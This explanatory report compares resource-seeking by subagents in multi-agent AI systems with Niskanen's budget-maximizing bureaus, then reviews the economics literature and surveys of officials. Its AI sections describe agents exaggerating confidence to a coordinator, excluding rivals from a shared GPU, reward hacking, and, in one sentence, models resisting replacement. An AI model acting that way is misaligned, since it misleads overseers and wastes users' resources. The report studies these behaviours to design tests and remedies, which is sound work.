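# Resource-Seeking by Subagents in Multi-Agent AI Systems, Compared with Budget-Seeking by Government Bureaus

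## What a subagent is, and what bureau-like behavior would look like

Many AI systems now divide a job among several agents. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine, reads the result and decides what to do next. The *orchestrator* is the agent or program that splits up the job, creates *subagents*, gives them resources and combines their results. A subagent works on one part of the job and reports its result to another component of the system. Agents use *tokens*, the units of text that language models process, for everything they read and write. Several subagents often draw on a *shared budget*, which is a limited supply of tokens, computing time, tool calls or money.

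In 1971 the American economist William Niskanen argued that government bureaus press for larger budgets than their work requires, and often get them. An orchestrated AI system appears to have a similar structure, in which each subagent has its own task and a claim on shared resources. This raises the question of whether a subagent would also try to increase its share.

### A research assistant with one million tokens

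A user might ask an AI research assistant whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in some region, and allow it one million tokens. The orchestrator might then give 300,000 to a search subagent to find relevant studies and data, 350,000 to a coding subagent to rerun the analysis, and 150,000 to a checking subagent to look for errors, keeping 200,000 for planning and writing the answer. This is an ordinary design. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes the same hierarchy and recommends the checking subagent because it can run tests without knowing how the code was written.

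The orchestrator writes each subagent's *local objective*, which is what that subagent has to achieve, as distinct from the goal of the whole system. In Anthropic's research product, the lead agent gives every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and task boundaries, according to the company's account, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Anthropic*. The model's developer also influences, through training, how thorough or brief the subagent tends to be.

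The user grants the system a million tokens, and the orchestrator divides them among its subagents. The orchestrator is therefore a *sponsor* (whoever grants the budget) to its subagents and a claimant when dealing with the user.

The user also pays the bill, often without seeing which agents incurred the cost. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session with four subagents in which the tools gave no token count for each call. When Garg asked where the money had gone, the orchestrator attributed more of the cost to its own status checks than to the subagents' duplicated reading. Garg treats that ranking as a hypothesis because nobody could check it. Better measurement is available in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can attribute a share of recent usage to subagents, according to Anthropic's documentation on costs. Another Anthropic platform lets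 the user set a spending cap that covers all subagents together. Without a cap, the user learns of the spending from the invoice (Avilla, 2026, *Budgets*).

In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The company attributes the excess to several agents reading the same context, messages between agents, and summaries written at each handoff. One team of subagents, divided into planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) puts the token use of Anthropic's research product at 3.75 times that of a single agent and 15 times that of an ordinary chat. Anthropic's documentation gives a figure of about 7 times a standard session for teams of Claude Code agents that plan before they act.

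A formula in *PACE* (2026) shows how overhead eats a fixed budget. If $K$ agents exchange messages over $T$ rounds under a ceiling of $B$ tokens, and agent $k$ needs $C_k$ tokens for prompts, role descriptions and message history, then each call has left for actual reasoning

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \max\left(0, \frac{B - \sum_k C_k}{K \cdot T}\right).$$

Suppose the research assistant's four agents talk for five rounds and each needs 60,000 tokens of such scaffolding. The scaffolding uses 240,000 tokens of the 1,000,000-token budget, which leaves 38,000 for each of the twenty calls. A single agent with the same overhead would have 940,000 tokens for one uninterrupted attempt.

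Some of the extra spending on subagents improves results. *SwarmBench* (2026) let a single agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much money as a group of subagents, and the group still did better on three of four tasks. But *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both designs equal budgets for thinking, and the single agent did better on questions that require chaining several facts together. That comparison matches requested budgets rather than reported token counts, which were unreliable. High spending alone is therefore poor evidence that any subagent sought a bigger budget.

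### The comparison, and five signs to look for

A *bureau* is an organization that lives on a grant from a sponsor and does not sell its output by the unit, such as a weather service funded by a legislature. Niskanen's basic argument requires that the sponsor cannot see the output's true cost and that the bureau gains from a larger grant. The first condition carries over to subagents fairly well. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why an orchestrator has less information than its subagents: each subagent has processed material that the orchestrator has not, nobody can easily infer a model's policy from its parameters, and the reasoning behind a result usually stays with the subagent that produced it. An orchestrator could request the full record, but reading it can take many tokens. In Garg's session,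 a casual check on one running subagent added tens of thousands of tokens of raw transcript to the orchestrator's memory.

Suppose the search subagent could have done its job with 200,000 tokens. The other 100,000 tokens in its grant are its *discretionary budget*, the amount above the minimum needed to produce its output. The second condition, that the subagent gains from having these extra tokens, is the doubtful one. Before asking whether it gains, it helps to know the five kinds of behavior that would be outward signs of budget-seeking.

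- *Overclaiming* is asking for more than the task needs. The search subagent has worked out that 200,000 tokens will do, and requests 300,000.
- *Overuse* is spending resources past the point where they are worth their cost to the whole system. The search subagent has the ten studies that matter and reads forty more, while the coding subagent runs short.
- *Hoarding* is holding resources that are not in use, so that others cannot have them. The coding subagent finishes with 90,000 tokens left and does not release them.
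- *Exclusion* is keeping rivals away from a shared resource. The coding subagent fills the queue for the only machine that runs code, and the checking subagent cannot run its tests.
- *Padding* is creating tasks or helpers that add to size and not to output. The checking subagent starts five helpers to proofread the same page.

Some of this behavior has appeared in simulations. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which three agents, A, B and C, were told to maximize their own profit and competed for 20 cheap hours on one graphics processor. Each agent's job took ten hours, in stages of six and four, so only two could finish at the low price. An agent that had just completed a stage could move one other agent to the head of the queue. A used this power after its first stage in four of six trials, but never for B, who was next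 in line. When the move was free, A and C tended to exclude B by forming an alliance that took all 20 hours, leaving B unable to finish. An $80 fee for each use weakened the alliance.

The same researchers gave an allocator three workers for a market-research job that suited two. Instead of leaving one idle, it wrote overlapping tasks for all three. The allocator had nothing to gain from a larger team, and poor planning explains this apparent padding at least as well as resource-seeking does.

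### Four ways the signs could arise

The signs describe conduct, and the same conduct can have quite different causes.

A subagent may seek more compute simply because it helps with the assigned task. Another simulation by Huang and colleagues shows how this motive alone can lead agents to overload a shared server. Five agents shared 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the requests totaled more than 20, the server multiplied each one by the square of 20 over the total. Each agent would therefore get 4 units if all five requested 4, but only 2 if all five requested 8. Under this rule, an agent always receives more by requesting more, whatever the others do, because its larger request outweighs the deeper cut it causes. An agent that cares only about the quality of its own output should therefore request 8. The experimenters tried three prompts: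 one put the agent's own quality first, one put staying within capacity first, and one ranked neither. The second and third did better than the first, but agents overloaded the server under all three. Agents don't need to value large budgets for their own sake to behave this way, since more computing power improved their work and the rule gave more to agents that requested more.

A habit of heavy resource use can also come from training. Suppose the developer trained the search subagent with a grader that gave higher scores to long lists of sources and did not penalize token use. The subagent would then read fifty studies where ten would do, without representing "a bigger budget" as a goal. If the extra sources only raise the grader's score, this is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the designers wanted it to measure. Training probably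 becomes a more important source of this habit as developers leave more decisions to the model. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that training would replace the hand-written prompts that fixed how many subagents to create. Training can also reduce resource use, and Epoch AI thought it would fix the tendency to start 50 agents for a simple task.

Selection can produce resource-seeking subagents even if no agent learns. A developer might try ten versions of the search subagent's instructions, keep the two whose reports score best, and write new variants of those. If versions that obtain more tokens write better reports, and the score doesn't account for token use, the developer will end up keeping the versions that ask for a lot of tokens. After enough rounds, the whole population looks greedy, although no single version changed its behavior.

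Sometimes nobody is charged for the tokens subagents use. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, subagents consume most of the tokens, but only the main agent's tokens carry a price, because the subagents run on a fixed local pool. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for a tool that runs agents, gives "unbudgeted" as the default state of a run. Ordinary work can then become wasteful. Willison quotes Anthropic on early versions of its research system, which started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes loops in which one agent writes a finding, another responds, and the two keep replying to each other, using tokens without making progress.

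The cause matters because the remedies differ. A price on tokens directly addresses the case where a subagent isn't charged for them, but it might do little about a habit learned in training. A hard limit caps token use whatever the cause. Telling an agent its budget is different from enforcing it. The countdown in Anthropic's *Task budgets* is advisory, and *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes a placebo-controlled experiment that separates the effect of the limit from the effect of announcing it.

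### No salary, no rank, no career

A bureau chief with a larger budget may get better pay, a higher rank and more staff, and will still be there next year to enjoy them. A subagent in the standard design ends when it returns its result, so the search subagent could benefit from 100,000 spare tokens for only a few minutes. This short lifespan removes the most obvious way a subagent could gain from a larger grant, and it is the best argument against the comparison with bureaus.

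That does not settle the matter, because none of the four routes above requires a career. A trained habit is stored in the model, which outlasts each subagent that runs on it, and selection works on instructions that a developer reuses. Anthropic also distinguishes short-lived subagents from "teammates," which stay alive across many assignments and accumulate context, so a teammate could in principle carry an advantage from one job into the next. Rauba and colleagues point to simulations in which models that faced replacement acted against their assigned goals. That would give an agent something to protect, though resisting replacement in a simulation is different from wanting tokens.

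### What a clean test needs

To distinguish budget-seeking from behavior that resembles it, an experiment needs a subagent that has information about its true need, a sponsor that lacks this information, and a request that the experimenter can compare with the need. It also needs a version of the same task in which the subagent gains nothing by asking for more. In the research assistant example, the search subagent could receive a job and a private record showing that the job takes exactly 200,000 tokens, then tell the orchestrator how many tokens it requires. In one version, it may use any surplus to raise its own score, and in the other, the surplus goes back to the pool. Misreading the record or adding a cautious margin would inflate requests in both versions, so the difference between the requests measures how much the prospect of gain adds.

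That control is needed because agents may overload a shared resource without any of them seeking more than its share. Agents overloaded one in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), and the proposed explanation is that similar models saw the same false patterns in a short history and all made their requests at the same time.

Accounting researchers have long run a similar test on people. A participant plays a manager who knows the actual cost of production, reports a cost to headquarters, and profits from any overstatement. Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, found that many participants claimed less than they could have. So, at least among humans, the chance to profit personally does not guarantee that managers will overclaim as much as they can.

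For AI agents, reports that can be checked against the truth and requests for resources appear in separate experiments. In *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), simulated traders report their positions to a manager who cannot observe them, while the simulator records the true positions, but the traders are not asking for a budget. In the shared-server experiment, agents do request computing power, but more power always improved their output, so there is no fixed need to compare their requests with.

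*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its setups, six agents each make a contribution, and a coordinator picks two for further attention based on the confidence each agent reports. The experimenters first fixed each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence, which the coordinator could not see. They then asked the same model to report again, either neutrally or under a rule that rewarded selection. The reward raised reported confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the neutral report, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating did so.

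A penalty for inaccuracy cut the increase to 0.070, but about half still crossed. This is because an agent that must overstate its confidence by $d$ to be selected, when selection is worth $b$, gains by exaggerating whenever $b > \eta d^2$, where $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\eta = 1$ and $d = 0.1$, any $b$ above 0.01 is enough. In a further experiment, where agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report, the average gap between report and belief was 0.325 under the accuracy penalty alone. It fell to 0.007 or 0.014 under two rules that also cancelled the gain from selection. Both rules are close to what economists call a *strategy-proof rule*, under which no one gains by misstating what they need.

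This is good evidence that current models will exaggerate to a coordinator when exaggeration is rewarded, and will mostly stop when it is not. However, the agents were reporting their confidence to get attention, not saying how many resources they needed. The experimenters had also told them what they would gain by being selected, so it is still unclear whether a subagent would ask for spare tokens if nobody had offered a reward for them.

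## Niskanen's model of the budget-maximizing bureau

William Niskanen worked as an analyst in and around the US Department of Defense before he wrote about bureaus. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the people who run a bureau want the largest budget they can get, as long as it covers the cost of what they have promised to produce. Economists at the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures, as his former student David Weimer recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013). Niskanen expanded his argument into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (Niskanen, 1971), which became the best-known case that bureaucracy makes government too large.

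### One package, take it or leave it

A bureau promises a year's output in exchange for a year's grant. Niskanen argued that this gives the bureau the power of a monopolist who can offer customers all or nothing, and he credited the insight to the economist Gordon Tullock. Claar (1998), in *An Incentive-Compatibility Approach to the Problem of Monitoring a Bureaucrat*, lists the three conditions that lead to oversized budgets in nearly all such models: the bureau is the only supplier, it alone knows its true costs, and it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Niskanen's bureau also knows how much its output is worth to the sponsor.

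Suppose a weather service lives on a grant from the legislature. Let $Q$ be the number of forecasts it produces in a year, in thousands, and let all sums be in millions of dollars. To the legislature, the forecasts are worth

$$V = 20Q - Q^2,$$

so each additional thousand is worth less than the one before. The least they can cost is

$$C = 8Q + 0.5Q^2,$$

so each additional thousand costs more than the one before.

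A legislature that knew both formulas would buy 4,000 forecasts, the quantity at which the value of a little more output, $20 - 2Q$, equals its cost, $8 + Q$. Those forecasts are worth 64 and cost 40, for a net gain of 24. Buying more would reduce the gain, because a fifth thousand would add 11 in value but 12.5 in cost.

But the legislature knows only the first formula. The bureau knows both, and it looks for the largest package that the legislature will still accept. The budget can't be more than the output is worth or less than it costs, so the bureau expands until the two are equal:

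$$20Q - Q^2 = 8Q + 0.5Q^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = 8.$$

The bureau offers the legislature 8,000 forecasts for 96. They are worth 96 and cost 96, so the net gain is zero. Refusing would also leave the legislature with zero, because the basic model gives it no alternative, so a tiny discount is enough to make it accept. If a legislator asks what 4,000 forecasts would cost, the bureau can answer that the cost is more than 64, and nobody outside the bureau can disprove it.

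The same doubling occurs whenever the value has the form $aQ - bQ^2$ and the cost has the form $cQ + dQ^2$. The efficient output is then $(a-c)/[2(b+d)]$, and the bureau supplies $(a-c)/(b+d)$.

The bureau spends all 96 on forecasts and produces them at the lowest possible cost for that number, so Niskanen pointed out that an analysis of cost-effectiveness would find nothing wrong. The loss comes from producing too many forecasts. The eighth thousand costs 15.5 and is worth 5, and the bureau covers the shortfall with the gain that the legislature would have had on the first four thousand.

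### When demand sets the limit

In this example, cost limits the bureau to 8,000 forecasts. If forecasts are cheap enough, the sponsor's demand limits it instead. Suppose a new computer cuts the cost to $2Q + 0.5Q^2$. Value and cost are now equal at 12,000 forecasts, but value peaks at 100 when the bureau produces 10,000. The legislature would pay less for any larger number, so a bureau that wants the largest budget produces 10,000. It receives 100 for work that could have cost 70, and Niskanen called the difference of 30 "fat."

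A bureau's incentive to save money depends on whether cost or demand limits its output. When cost is the limit, the bureau has good reason to find savings because they let it grow. Once demand is the limit, further savings change neither its output nor its budget, and the bureau only needs its costs to use up that budget. Niskanen expected new bureaus to be careful with money, and older bureaus or those with fast-growing demand to be careless. He also warned that an analyst looking for waste should expect no help from the bureau, which has no reason to reveal its lowest possible cost or even to know it.

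### What an official gains from a large budget

The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, thinks Niskanen chose the wrong goal. He compares two officials. Abe has a budget of ten million dollars but must spend 9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves 100,000 dollars for himself, his secretary and the office rent. Bernie has one million dollars and no duties, so he has the better job even though his budget is a tenth the size of Abe's. Friedman concludes that officials want the surplus of their budget over the lowest possible cost of doing their work, and he wonders whether anyone else has proposed the same change.

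Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had done so in 1974, calling the surplus the discretionary budget. Niskanen took up the idea a year later in *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975). According to Weimer, Niskanen had been troubled that in the most common case, where cost limits output, bureaus in his model produced too much but never wasted anything.

The weather service behaves quite differently if it wants only the discretionary budget. It then maximizes the gap between what the legislature will pay and what the work costs,

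$$V - C = 12Q - 1.5Q^2,$$

which is largest at $Q = 4$. The bureau supplies the efficient 4,000 forecasts, but it takes 64 for work costing 40 and keeps the 24 that would have been the legislature's gain.

Civil service rules forbid officials from taking the 24 home, so they spend it on perquisites. Weimer counts among these the easier life of a manager who doesn't make sure everyone is fully employed. Claar's examples include redecorated offices, frequent conferences and mugs with the bureau's logo, all of which can look to the sponsor like part of the cost of the work. The bureau also has to hide the surplus, since a sponsor that discovered the true cost would cut the next grant.

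The best reply to Friedman is that a large budget brings benefits a surplus can't. Niskanen argued in 1968 that salary, reputation, power, patronage and the ease of making changes all grow with the total budget. Abe has to hide a surplus, but he can tell a bigger agency that is hiring that he already runs a ten-million-dollar program. These benefits give officials some reason to want a large budget, but that hardly shows they would give up every spare dollar to get one. Niskanen's revised model allows for both motives, because the official's income and perquisites depend on output as well as on the discretionary budget. An official with mixed motives might settle on 6,000 forecasts, which bring in 84, cost 66 and leave a surplus of 18.

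Some officials don't seek personal gain. Niskanen returned to his theory in a chapter of *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991), where, Weimer reports, he accepted that some bureaucrats are zealots for their bureau's output. He said he had been a zealot for efficiency himself. A zealot for weather forecasts would also supply 8,000 of them, because that is the most any acceptable budget can cover. With the new computer, the zealot would produce 12,000, more than the budget-maximizer would, and would accept a smaller budget of 96 to do so.

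A subagent with a local objective, such as finding every relevant study, is much like a zealot in a bureau. Niskanen's oversupply result could therefore apply to a subagent that pursues output without regard for the resources it uses.

### How to tell the two motives apart

The sponsoring legislature's dissatisfaction does not show whether a bureau wants the largest budget or the largest surplus, because the legislature gains nothing in either case. It pays 96 for output worth 96 if the bureau maximizes its budget, and 64 for output worth 64 if the bureau maximizes its surplus.

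The bureau's accounts can help show which budget it is maximizing. If it wants the largest total budget, it produces forecasts efficiently but produces too many. To establish this, an investigator would have to show that the last forecasts cost more than they were worth, which requires estimating the value of forecasts. If the bureau wants the largest discretionary budget, it produces the right number of forecasts but spends 16,000 dollars on each when 10,000 dollars would have been enough. An investigator could find this excess by working out the lowest possible cost, without judging how many forecasts the country needs.

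Niskanen suggested comparing bureaus with private firms that make the same product, but such comparisons have to account for how much each produces. The budget-maximizing weather service spends 12,000 dollars on each forecast, while a private firm producing half as many would spend 10,000 dollars, because the cost per forecast rises with output. A study that looked only at unit costs would mistake this difference for waste. This is one reason the empirical record on the theory, which Weimer calls mixed, is hard to interpret.

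A windfall distinguishes the two motives more clearly. Suppose a donor gives the weather service a building that saves it 13.5 a year, however many forecasts it produces. A bureau that wants the largest budget now expands to 9,000 forecasts, and its grant rises from 96 to 99. A bureau that wants the largest discretionary budget still supplies 4,000 forecasts for a grant of 64, and its surplus grows from 24 to 37.5.

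An experimenter could run the same test on the search subagent from the minimum-wage example by giving it a free store of documents that saves it 50,000 tokens. If the subagent seeks more output, it should read more studies, but if it seeks slack, it should request the same grant as before even though it has less to do. The first response points to what this report calls overuse, and the second to overclaiming. It is less obvious what a subagent would do with slack. The closest parallel to an official's perquisites may be an easier life, since a subagent with tokens to spare can reread whole files instead of keeping notes.

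### Paying by the unit

Niskanen's result depends mostly on the all-or-nothing offer. *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (Conybeare, 1984) shows that the offer is equivalent to charging the sponsor the most it would pay for each successive unit. In the example, the legislature in effect pays 19 for the first thousand forecasts, 17 for the second, and so on down to 5 for the eighth, for a total of 96.

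Conybeare also reports a simple defense that Thompson proposed in 1973. The legislature knows how much it values forecasts, so it can answer any offer with a flat price per unit, equal to the value of the last unit. If the weather service offers 8,000 forecasts, the legislature replies that at that volume it will pay 4,000 dollars for each, or 32 million dollars in total. The bureau can't produce them for that amount and has to offer fewer. The legislature can do this without knowing the bureau's costs.

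In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe (1983) objected that Niskanen's legislature behaves irrationally, because it tells the bureau how much it values the output and then lets the bureau choose, although in real budgeting the legislature decides last. In their own model, a legislative committee pays the same price for every unit of output, and the outcome depends on whether the committee or the bureau reveals its information first.

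Suppose the committee reveals its demand. At a price of $p$ per unit, it will buy $(20-p)/2$ thousand forecasts. The bureau knows this and wants to set the price that brings in the most money. That price is 10, which would sell 5,000 forecasts for a total of 50, but producing them would cost 52.5. The bureau therefore charges 10.4, the closest price that covers its costs. The committee buys 4,800 forecasts for a total of 49.92, and the committee's net gain is 23.04.

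Now suppose the committee hides its demand and makes the bureau first state how many forecasts it would supply at each possible price. At any price, the bureau gets the largest budget by promising as many forecasts as it can fund at that price, so it does best to reveal its true average cost. For example, it offers 4,000 forecasts at a price of 10 and 8,000 at a price of 12. The committee picks 4,000 forecasts for 40, which is the efficient output, and keeps the whole gain of 24.

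Hiding demand is therefore worth only 0.96 to the legislature, while moving from a package to a unit price is worth 23.04. Hiding demand matters more when forecasts are cheap. With the new computer, a bureau that knows the committee's demand sets a price of 10 and sells 5,000 forecasts for 50, although they cost only 22.5. The committee gains 25. If it had hidden its demand, it would have bought 6,000 forecasts for 30 and gained 54. The bureau that knew the committee's demand was too small in this case, which can't happen in Niskanen's model.

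Unit prices work less well against a bureau that wants slack. Miller and Moe note that an official who values the gap between budget and cost behaves like a private contractor seeking profit. Their formulas for a contractor complete the comparison for the original weather service:

| How the sponsor buys | What the bureau wants | Output (thousands) | Budget | Least cost | Discretionary budget | Sponsor's net gain |
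|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One package | Largest budget | 8 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| One package | Discretionary budget | 4 | 64 | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Unit price, demand revealed | Largest budget | 4.8 | 49.92 | 49.92 | 0 | 23.04 |
| Unit price, demand revealed | Discretionary budget | 2.4 | 36.48 | 22.08 | 14.40 | 5.76 |
| Unit price, demand hidden | Largest budget | 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 24 |
| Unit price, demand hidden | Discretionary budget | 3 | 33 | 28.50 | 4.50 | 18 |

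A bureau that wants slack keeps some under every arrangement, and under a unit price it also produces too little. So it helps a sponsor to find out which kind of bureau it faces before choosing how to pay.

Conybeare disputes the benchmark behind these comparisons. He argues that a competitive industry would expand until average cost equals the price, which here means 4,800 forecasts. On that view, the outcome with revealed demand is right and 4,000 is slightly too few. Niskanen used the same benchmark in 1968, and the bureau in his numerical example produced two-thirds more than a competitive industry would. By Miller and Moe's benchmark, it would have produced twice the efficient amount. Which benchmark is right depends on why costs rise. If suppliers charge more as the bureau buys more, part of the increase is a gain to them, but if each extra forecast takes more work, the extra resources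 are used up. The second case applies to a subagent that has to reread a growing history at every step.

### What else weakens the bureau

In Niskanen's model, the sponsor gets nothing if it refuses the bureau's offer. *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* (Gill 1995) describes how Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal replaced this with a fallback, such as last year's budget. The lower the fallback, the larger the budget the bureau can win. Suppose the weather service's budget reverts to 18 for 2,000 forecasts if the legislature rejects its proposal. That fallback gives the legislature a net gain of 18, so the proposal must give it at least as much. The largest proposal the legislature would accept is 6,000 forecasts for 66, down from 8,000 forecasts when the alternative was nothing.

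A sponsor can also check the costs a bureau reports. Gill describes a model by Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen in which an agency that exaggerates its costs may get a larger budget but risks detection and a penalty, while the legislature pays for each increase in monitoring. More monitoring reduces exaggeration, and agencies with cautious chiefs exaggerate less. Even without monitoring, exaggeration can shrink an agency's budget if the higher price makes the sponsor cut its order sharply. The agency then does better by reporting a low cost.

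The sponsor can also pay the bureau to report its cost honestly. Claar adapts a rule for regulating monopolies under which the bureau loses nothing by doing so. Suppose that every forecast costs the same to produce, and the legislature thinks any cost between 8 and 12 per thousand is equally likely. Under the rule, a bureau that reports 10 sells 4,000 forecasts at a price of 12 per thousand, less a small fixed charge, and ends up with a surplus of 6. A legislature that already knew the cost was 10 would buy 5,000 forecasts and gain 25, but under the rule it gains 18 because it has to give the bureau a reason to report honestly.

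Niskanen's preferred remedy was competition. He wanted governments to encourage new bureaus, let existing ones produce each other's services, and move work to whichever performed better. He thought reformers made the problem worse when they merged bureaus with similar functions. He also suggested cutting the pay of a bureau's top officials when its budget rose for the same output, and contracting services out to private firms.

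Miller and Moe also favor competition between bureaus. Rival bids reveal what the work costs, so the outcome moves toward 4,000 forecasts at a price of 10 even if the committee has revealed its demand. They are much less supportive of contracting out. A single contractor facing a committee with known demand would supply 2,400 forecasts and leave the committee a gain of 5.76, compared with 23.04 under a budget-maximizing bureau. To protect competition, Niskanen proposed antitrust rules that would keep bureaus from dividing the work among themselves. Gill cites a model by Mackay and Weaver in which two agencies with interchangeable services always gain by merging and often gain by colluding.

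Miller and Moe blame oversized government mostly on legislatures, because Niskanen's result recurs when the legislators who most want a bureau's output oversee it. In their example, the legislature has three equal groups that each pay a third of the budget, and the group that wants forecasts most forms the oversight committee. In their extreme case, the middle group has average demand and the third group places no positive value on forecasts. The committee can then pass any package that the middle group will tolerate, and a bureau that knows this again gets 96 for 8,000 forecasts. The committee gains 53.3, the middle group breaks even, and the third group loses 53.3.

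An orchestrator can be in the committee's position. If its developer scores it on the quality of the final answer and the user pays for the tokens, it has an incentive to approve more work than the user would want, even if the subagents don't seek extra tokens.

### The same assumptions for a subagent

An orchestrator is in most respects a stronger sponsor than a legislature. It can often read a subagent's logs, and it can replace a subagent without a political fight. It can also rerun a job, whereas a legislature can't repeat a year with a smaller weather service to see whether the forecasts get worse. If the search subagent asks for 300,000 tokens, the orchestrator can try the job again with 200,000 and compare the reports.

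These checks also use tokens. A 200,000-token trial that uncovers 100,000 tokens of excess per job recovers the tokens it used only after two more jobs of the same kind, so it makes sense for routine work but much less for a one-off question. If every available subagent runs on the same model, a replacement may well give the same inflated estimate, even without collusion.

In the standard design, the orchestrator sets the subagent's token budget and the subagent never makes an offer. Something close to Niskanen's bargain can still arise partway through a job. A coding subagent that has used its 350,000 tokens might report that it needs another 100,000 to finish. If half-written code is useless and only this subagent has information on how much work remains, the orchestrator has to grant the extra tokens or start again.

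The last assumption in the table helps the sponsor, but Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen doubted that it held even for legislatures.

| Assumption about the bureau and its sponsor | It would hold for a subagent when | It would fail when |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau wants a larger budget or more slack | Its objective or training rewards output and ignores token use | Its score falls as it uses more tokens, and spare tokens bring it no benefit |
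| Only the bureau knows the least cost | The job is new and its log is too long to read | The orchestrator has records of similar jobs or can afford a rerun |
| The bureau knows what its output is worth to the sponsor | The instructions disclose the total budget and the importance of the task | The orchestrator asks for an estimate before disclosing either |
| The bureau offers one package | The subagent asks for more tokens to finish work that is useless half-done | The orchestrator sets the grant, pays in stages or asks for several options |
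| Refusal leaves the sponsor with nothing | The subagent alone holds the files or context that the job needs | The orchestrator has a usable draft or can do the job itself |
| The bureau has no competitor | Only one subagent has the necessary tool, or all candidates share one model's habits | The orchestrator can compare estimates from different models |
| Exaggeration carries no penalty | The subagent ends with its task and nobody reviews its estimate | The developer compares estimates with actual use and retrains or replaces the model |
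| The overseer wants more output than those who pay | The developer scores the orchestrator on quality alone, and the user pays | The user sets a cap, or the orchestrator's score includes cost |
| The sponsor can measure the output it receives | The result is easy to check, such as code that must pass tests | The result is open-ended, such as a claim to have searched thoroughly |

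## What tests of the model found in real agencies

Niskanen argues that officials want larger budgets, that they gain personally when their budgets grow, and that they can get more than the sponsor would freely choose because they control the offer. Researchers have mostly tested these claims one at a time. Blais and Dion's 1991 volume collects such work, including chapters on officials' careers, votes, unions and attitudes. Testing the whole model at once is harder because, as Weimer points out, the tester has to assume something about how the sponsor oversees the bureau. A modest budget could mean that officials wanted little, or that they wanted a lot but the legislature was strict.

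### What officials say they want

The simplest test is to ask them. The American State Administrators Project has surveyed the heads of US state agencies since 1964, and Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used eight of its surveys, the last from 1998. They classified each agency head by two preferences, one about the head's own agency and one about the state's budget as a whole:

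| | Wants the state budget to grow | Does not want the state budget to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Wants own agency to grow | Aggrandizer | Advocate |
| Does not want own agency to grow | Altruist | Abider |

McCaskill, Kiel and colleagues (2018) report in *Successful Resource Seeking Strategies* that most agency heads were aggrandizers, 62% in 1964 and 56% in 1998. But a substantial proportion wanted no expansion at all, and the share who wanted their own agency to grow by 15% or more clearly declined in the 1990s.

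These figures only partly support each side of the debate. Most agency heads wanted growth, as Niskanen would expect. But the officials in his model want the largest budget the sponsor will tolerate, and the 62% includes people who would have been content with a small increase. The label "Aggrandizer" is also a little unfair, because someone who wants both the agency and the whole state budget to grow may simply think the state should do more. The Advocate, who wants more for one agency and nothing extra for the rest, looks more self-interested.

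In *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, Arapis and Bowling (2020) analyzed surveys from 1974 to 2008 that covered about 9,500 state administrators, and found a notable number who wanted neither their agency nor the state budget to expand. This preference was associated with the administrators' own characteristics and attitudes, and also with the governor, the groups the agency served, and the state's budgeting rules and finances. Some of these influences persisted over the decades, while others appeared only in some periods. An official's desire for a larger budget therefore seems to depend partly on the official's surroundings, while Niskanen's model treats it as fixed.

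*Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (2006) reports that state agency heads who cared about the broad public interest, or about being accountable and open with their budgets, tended to want less growth.

In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan compared federal managers' views on spending with those of the general public. She used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 with members of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers of the US government. The magazine Government Executive (2002) reported that the executives were more supportive than the public of increased spending on only two of 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid. It also reported that about 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, the federal pension program, compared with fewer than 10% of the executives.

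Dolan also checked whether officials made an exception for their own departments. Executives at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought public schools, which were outside their department, more deserving of an increase. These results count against the view that officials reliably favor their own programs.

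But comparing executives with the public is a lenient test. As Dolan acknowledged, people who call the government wasteful still tend to ask for more spending when a pollster names a particular program. An official could want less spending than the public does and still want more than the program is worth. Executives also know more about what the government already spends, which could partly explain why fewer of them ask for "more." And an executive's opinion about health care as a national priority isn't a budget request for the executive's own office.

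Another weakness of both kinds of survey is that officials lose nothing by answering untruthfully, and those who want a bigger budget have no reason to admit it to a researcher. Arapis and Bowling note that administrators may also request more or less than they want. However, an official who simply wanted to look modest would probably not have said in the state survey that the agency should grow by 15%.

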